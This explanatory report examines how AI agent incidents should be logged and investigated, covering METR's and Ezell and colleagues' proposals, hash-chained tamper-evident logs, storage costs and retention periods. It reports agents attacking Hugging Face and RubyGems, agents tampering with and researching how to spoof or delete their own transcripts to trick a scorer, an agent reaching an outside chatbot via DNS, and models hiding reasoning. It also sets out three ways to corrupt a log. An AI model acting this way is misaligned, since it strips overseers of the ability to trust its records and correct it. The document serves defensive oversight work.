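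The proposal separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would contain a redacted log, the exact model and software versions, settings such as the random seed, and a description of each tool. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes to the model and software, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For a shopping agent, the tool state includes the contents of the cart.

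### What METR wants outsiders to be able to do

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR asks which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also asks whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

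Investigators would need complete transcripts or the agents' working environments, interviews with staff, and access to every model involved so that they could run it in similar situations. They would also run AI classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents had happened during training. The most thorough investigation would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

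*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a good reason for the demand to run the models. A harmful action alone doesn't establish a harmful motive, and the post reports that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

### Where the proposals agree and what they omit

Both proposals call for complete transcripts that include the reasoning, information about how the developer trained the model, and the chance to run the same model again. OpenAI's outside investigators, who started work the day after METR's post, got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model.

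Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period without saying how long it should be. They also assume the log is unaltered, since nothing on their list would reveal that an agent had changed it. They ask for the logs of every model in a system but not for a record of which agent delegated a task to which. Without that record, METR's question about collusion would be hard to answer. The Decoder's account of METR's proposal mentions no retention period and no check that transcripts are intact. Neither text includes the victim's own logs, though OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised the July intrusion as one incident only by comparing evidence.

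### What developers could object to

Ezell and colleagues accept that storage costs and privacy limit how long developers keep logs. They add that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from keeping thorough records, because those records can count against them.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. A full transcript can reveal how a company trains and tests models that competitors have never seen. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. A company can reduce this risk by letting outsiders read the material on its premises and removing confidential passages before publication, but the terms can be very restrictive. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redacted any part of it, though it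 redacted nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so this is weak evidence of how the company would use a veto over raw transcripts. METR expects different terms in future.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply, and other people need to see the evidence. This argument is strong for questions about motives, because OpenAI and its outside investigators interpreted the same agents differently. It matters less for facts that anyone with access can check, such as which tool call used a given credential.

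The security objection is the hardest to answer. Investigators would be running a model that had recently attacked another company, and its transcripts may contain working attack code and live credentials. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key it used for public models, then systematically probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably refuse to send dangerous material elsewhere, but it would have much less reason to turn away investigators who work on its own isolated machines, one of the arrangements Ezell and colleagues suggest.

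### A minimum record for one tool call

Neither proposal provides a form that software could fill in for every action. Eight fields would cover most of what an investigator needs to know about one tool call. The values here are invented.

| Field | Supplier case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Times of request and result | 02:14:12.031 and 02:14:12.840 UTC | In what order? |
| Agent and parent agent | run-4472, started by launcher-09 | Which agent acted? |
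| Human or service authority | Nightly maintenance job, set up by the accounts manager | Under whose authority? |
| Credential identifier | K4 | Which agent acted, and under whose authority? |
| Exact input | "update-suppliers" with 40 account numbers | What did it do, and why? |
| Exact output | "40 rows changed" | What did it do? |
| Model and software version | Exact model version and build number | Why? |
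| Container identifier | c-81f3 | What did it do, and which agent acted? |

Investigators can use the credential identifier to find the matching CloudTrail entries, and the container identifier to find the kernel's record of any programs the call started. They need the model version to rerun the right model.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to record each sub-agent's parent. The paper presents a UK AI Security Institute tool for reading long transcripts and demonstrates it on a single run, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 carried out a machine-learning research project. The main agent made 554 tool calls and deployed 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. A log of the main agent alone would have missed most of the work. The log should also include the parent's instruction to each sub-agent, although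 Pilditch and colleagues warn that a sub-agent may do something other than what the parent asked.

To find out why the agent made a call, an investigator also needs the text the model had read by then. Usually the investigator can rebuild that text from the instructions and all the earlier outputs, but not if the software has replaced part of the history with a summary, as happened eight times in that run. The software should therefore save each summary as well.

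The software should record each tool request before it runs the tool, and record the result afterwards. If it records only finished calls, a command that deletes the agent's own container will leave no entry. The recorder should also run somewhere the agent cannot reach. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and treat the systems that record and display them as security-critical.

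### Three ways to corrupt a log

None of the eight fields shows whether the record is intact. A tamper-evident log adds a value that ties each record to everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

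A toy function simple enough to work by hand multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the number in the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. In this example, h₀ is 5 and three records state that the agent changed 12, 40 and 3 supplier entries.

| Record | Value in the honest log | Value after changing 40 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First: 12 | 47 | 47 |
| Second: 40, later 4 | 78 | 42 |
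| Third: 3 | 64 | 6 |

This function would be useless in practice, because changing 40 to 137 leaves every value the same. Nobody has published a practical way to change an input to SHA-256 and get the same hash.

An intruder who changes 40 to 4 in the second record but leaves the stored values alone breaks the chain, because that record no longer produces 78. An intruder with full control of the log can also recalculate the later values, which leaves a consistent log ending in 6. To catch this, the company needs to regularly send an anchor, made up of the latest value and the number of entries, to an organisation the intruder can't reach. If that organisation holds 64 for the third entry, the altered log fails the check. With an anchor every 1,000 entries, the investigator also learns which block of 1,000 contains the earliest change.

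**Missing final entries.** If the intruder deletes the third record, the log ends in 78 and both remaining links are still correct. An outside anchor reveals that an entry is missing but can't restore it. To recover the entry, the company needs a copy in separate storage that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Entries not yet transferred are still at risk. On the busiest day in the recovered Hugging Face log, which had an action every 11 seconds, hourly transfers would have left up to about 330 entries exposed. A closing entry at the end of each run also helps, though its absence could also mean the run crashed.

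**An entry can be false when it is written.** Suppose the agent takes over the recorder and makes it write "listed suppliers" when the agent has updated them. Every link is correct and the anchor matches, but the separate store holds a faithful copy of a false statement. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the ExploitGym agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their effort to trick the scorer. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. More broadly, 25 of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* involved both deception and actions beyond the agent's remit.

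To expose a false entry, investigators need a second record from a different source. In the supplier case, CloudTrail could show that K4 ran "update-suppliers" at 02:14:12 if the company had switched on data events, and the database's change history could show the 40 new numbers. A monitoring service that receives its entries from the compromised recorder can't serve as the second record, because it will repeat whatever the recorder wrote. Two systems are also not independent if one stolen administrator credential gives access to both.

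### What it would cost to store

Consider an incident with 17,600 tool calls, about as many as Hugging Face recovered, 1,300 long transcripts and 10,000 memory images. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- A tool-call record has 1 KB of times and identifiers, 3 KB of input and 16 KB of output.
- Every transcript is as long as the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, 13 million tokens including tool results. A token takes four bytes, and the software stores each piece of text once.
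- A memory image takes 10 MB for a small container, 2 GB for a larger sandbox or 64 GB for a whole host.
- The company keeps one uncompressed copy and pays two cents per gigabyte a month, an assumed round price that excludes retrieval.

| Evidence | Size of each | Total | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,600 tool-call records | 20 KB | 0.35 GB | $0.08 |
| 1,300 transcripts | 52 MB | 68 GB | $16 |
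| 10,000 images of small containers | 10 MB | 100 GB | $24 |
| 10,000 images of larger sandboxes | 2 GB | 20 TB | $4,800 |
| 10,000 images of whole hosts | 64 GB | 640 TB | $153,600 |

The chain adds 32 bytes per tool call, or about 0.6 MB in total. Even if the transcripts were a hundred times larger than assumed, they would cost less to store than the sandbox images. Reading them is expensive, though. OpenAI's outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time on roughly this many.

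A log of full requests repeats the early text every time the software resends the conversation. If *n* requests each add the same amount of text, the log is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 times as long as the conversation, or about 278 times as long for 554 requests. Replacing the earlier text with a short summary at eight evenly spaced points would cut that to about 31 times. Software can avoid the repetition by saving each new piece of text once and recording which pieces made up each request.

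The cost objection is more convincing for a company that keeps everything. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its own incidents. If each were 52 MB, they would take up 25 petabytes and cost $6 million a year to store at the assumed price, though most are probably far shorter.

### How long to keep each layer

Memory images are large and contain many secrets, while a list of times and identifiers is small and contains little private text. This suggests setting different retention periods for them.

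| Layer | Normal period |
|---|---|
| Times, identifiers, versions, fingerprints and anchors | 24 months |
| Full text from agents that can spend money, change live systems or reach the internet | 12 months |
| Full text from other agents | 90 days |
| Memory images | 14 days |

The 14-day retention period is based on the July attack, in which OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents. A company that makes 10,000 sandbox images a month would have about 9 TB in storage at any time if it kept each image for 14 days, compared with 240 TB if it kept them for a year.

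The longest delay in the 2026 cases is a better guide to how long to keep the full text. Anthropic found its January incident after about seven months. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in November, describes a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software service, that independent researchers had only recently discovered. Twelve months allows some margin. The shorter period for other agents follows Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. Any legal minimum would override that shorter period.

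The chain must survive these deletions. If rᵢ contains the full text of a tool call, nobody can check the link once the text is gone. The chained record should therefore hold only fingerprints of the input and output, with the text stored elsewhere. A fingerprint can still reveal short text such as an account number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes that value along with the text. Once the value is gone, however, nobody can check a recovered copy of the text against the fingerprint.

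A legal hold should suspend all four periods, and software should start it without waiting for a lawyer when any of the following happens:

- Someone outside the company reports an unexplained action or finds one of its credentials.
- A monitor flags an agent for leaving its sandbox, changing permissions, deleting backups or interfering with logs.
- The chain fails a check, or two independent records disagree.
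- Another company reports similar behaviour by the same model or agent software.
- The company expects a lawsuit or receives a request from an authority.

The fields in the minimum record determine which data to hold. The software would stop deleting data about the agent, its parent and sub-agents, other runs that used the same credential, and containers on the same host. Staff would also ask the cloud and model providers to keep their copies. If nobody confirms the hold within 30 days, normal deletion should resume, because otherwise false alarms will gradually make every retention period indefinite.

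An automatic hold can be quick enough to preserve the contents of memory. In an OpenAI report that Rein links to, an agent used DNS, the internet's name lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, which was ample time to copy a container.

### What stored reasoning adds

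Reasoning traces are often the most direct evidence of motive. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. In the same study, penalising such thoughts could teach models to hide them, so a developer that trains its models this way makes their future traces less reliable as evidence. Rein finds that current agents are rather bad at concealment, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs.

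Models may come to solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigators would then learn less about an agent's motives from transcripts, even if no developer set out to hide anything. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

Such a change would weaken some inferences much more than others. To use invented figures, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent had a certain motive. Suppose also that an agent without the motive would write it down 2% of the time.

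| How often an agent with the motive writes it down | Chance of the motive if the transcript states it | Chance of the motive if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 20% | 91% | 45% |

A stated motive remains good evidence in both rows, but its absence in the second row gives the investigator almost no information. An agent that writes false reasoning for its readers would raise the 2%, making a stated motive weaker evidence too.

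Companies should still store the agent's reasoning, because nobody can tell in advance which transcripts will contain a stated motive. If the agent's operator receives only a summary of that reasoning, the model's provider would have to keep the original.

If transcripts become less informative about motive, METR's demand to run every model involved will become more important, and developers can meet it only if they keep those models. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, which would cost $40 a month to store at the price assumed above. Keeping a model helps only if investigators are also allowed to run it, and they could not run the prototype from the July attack.
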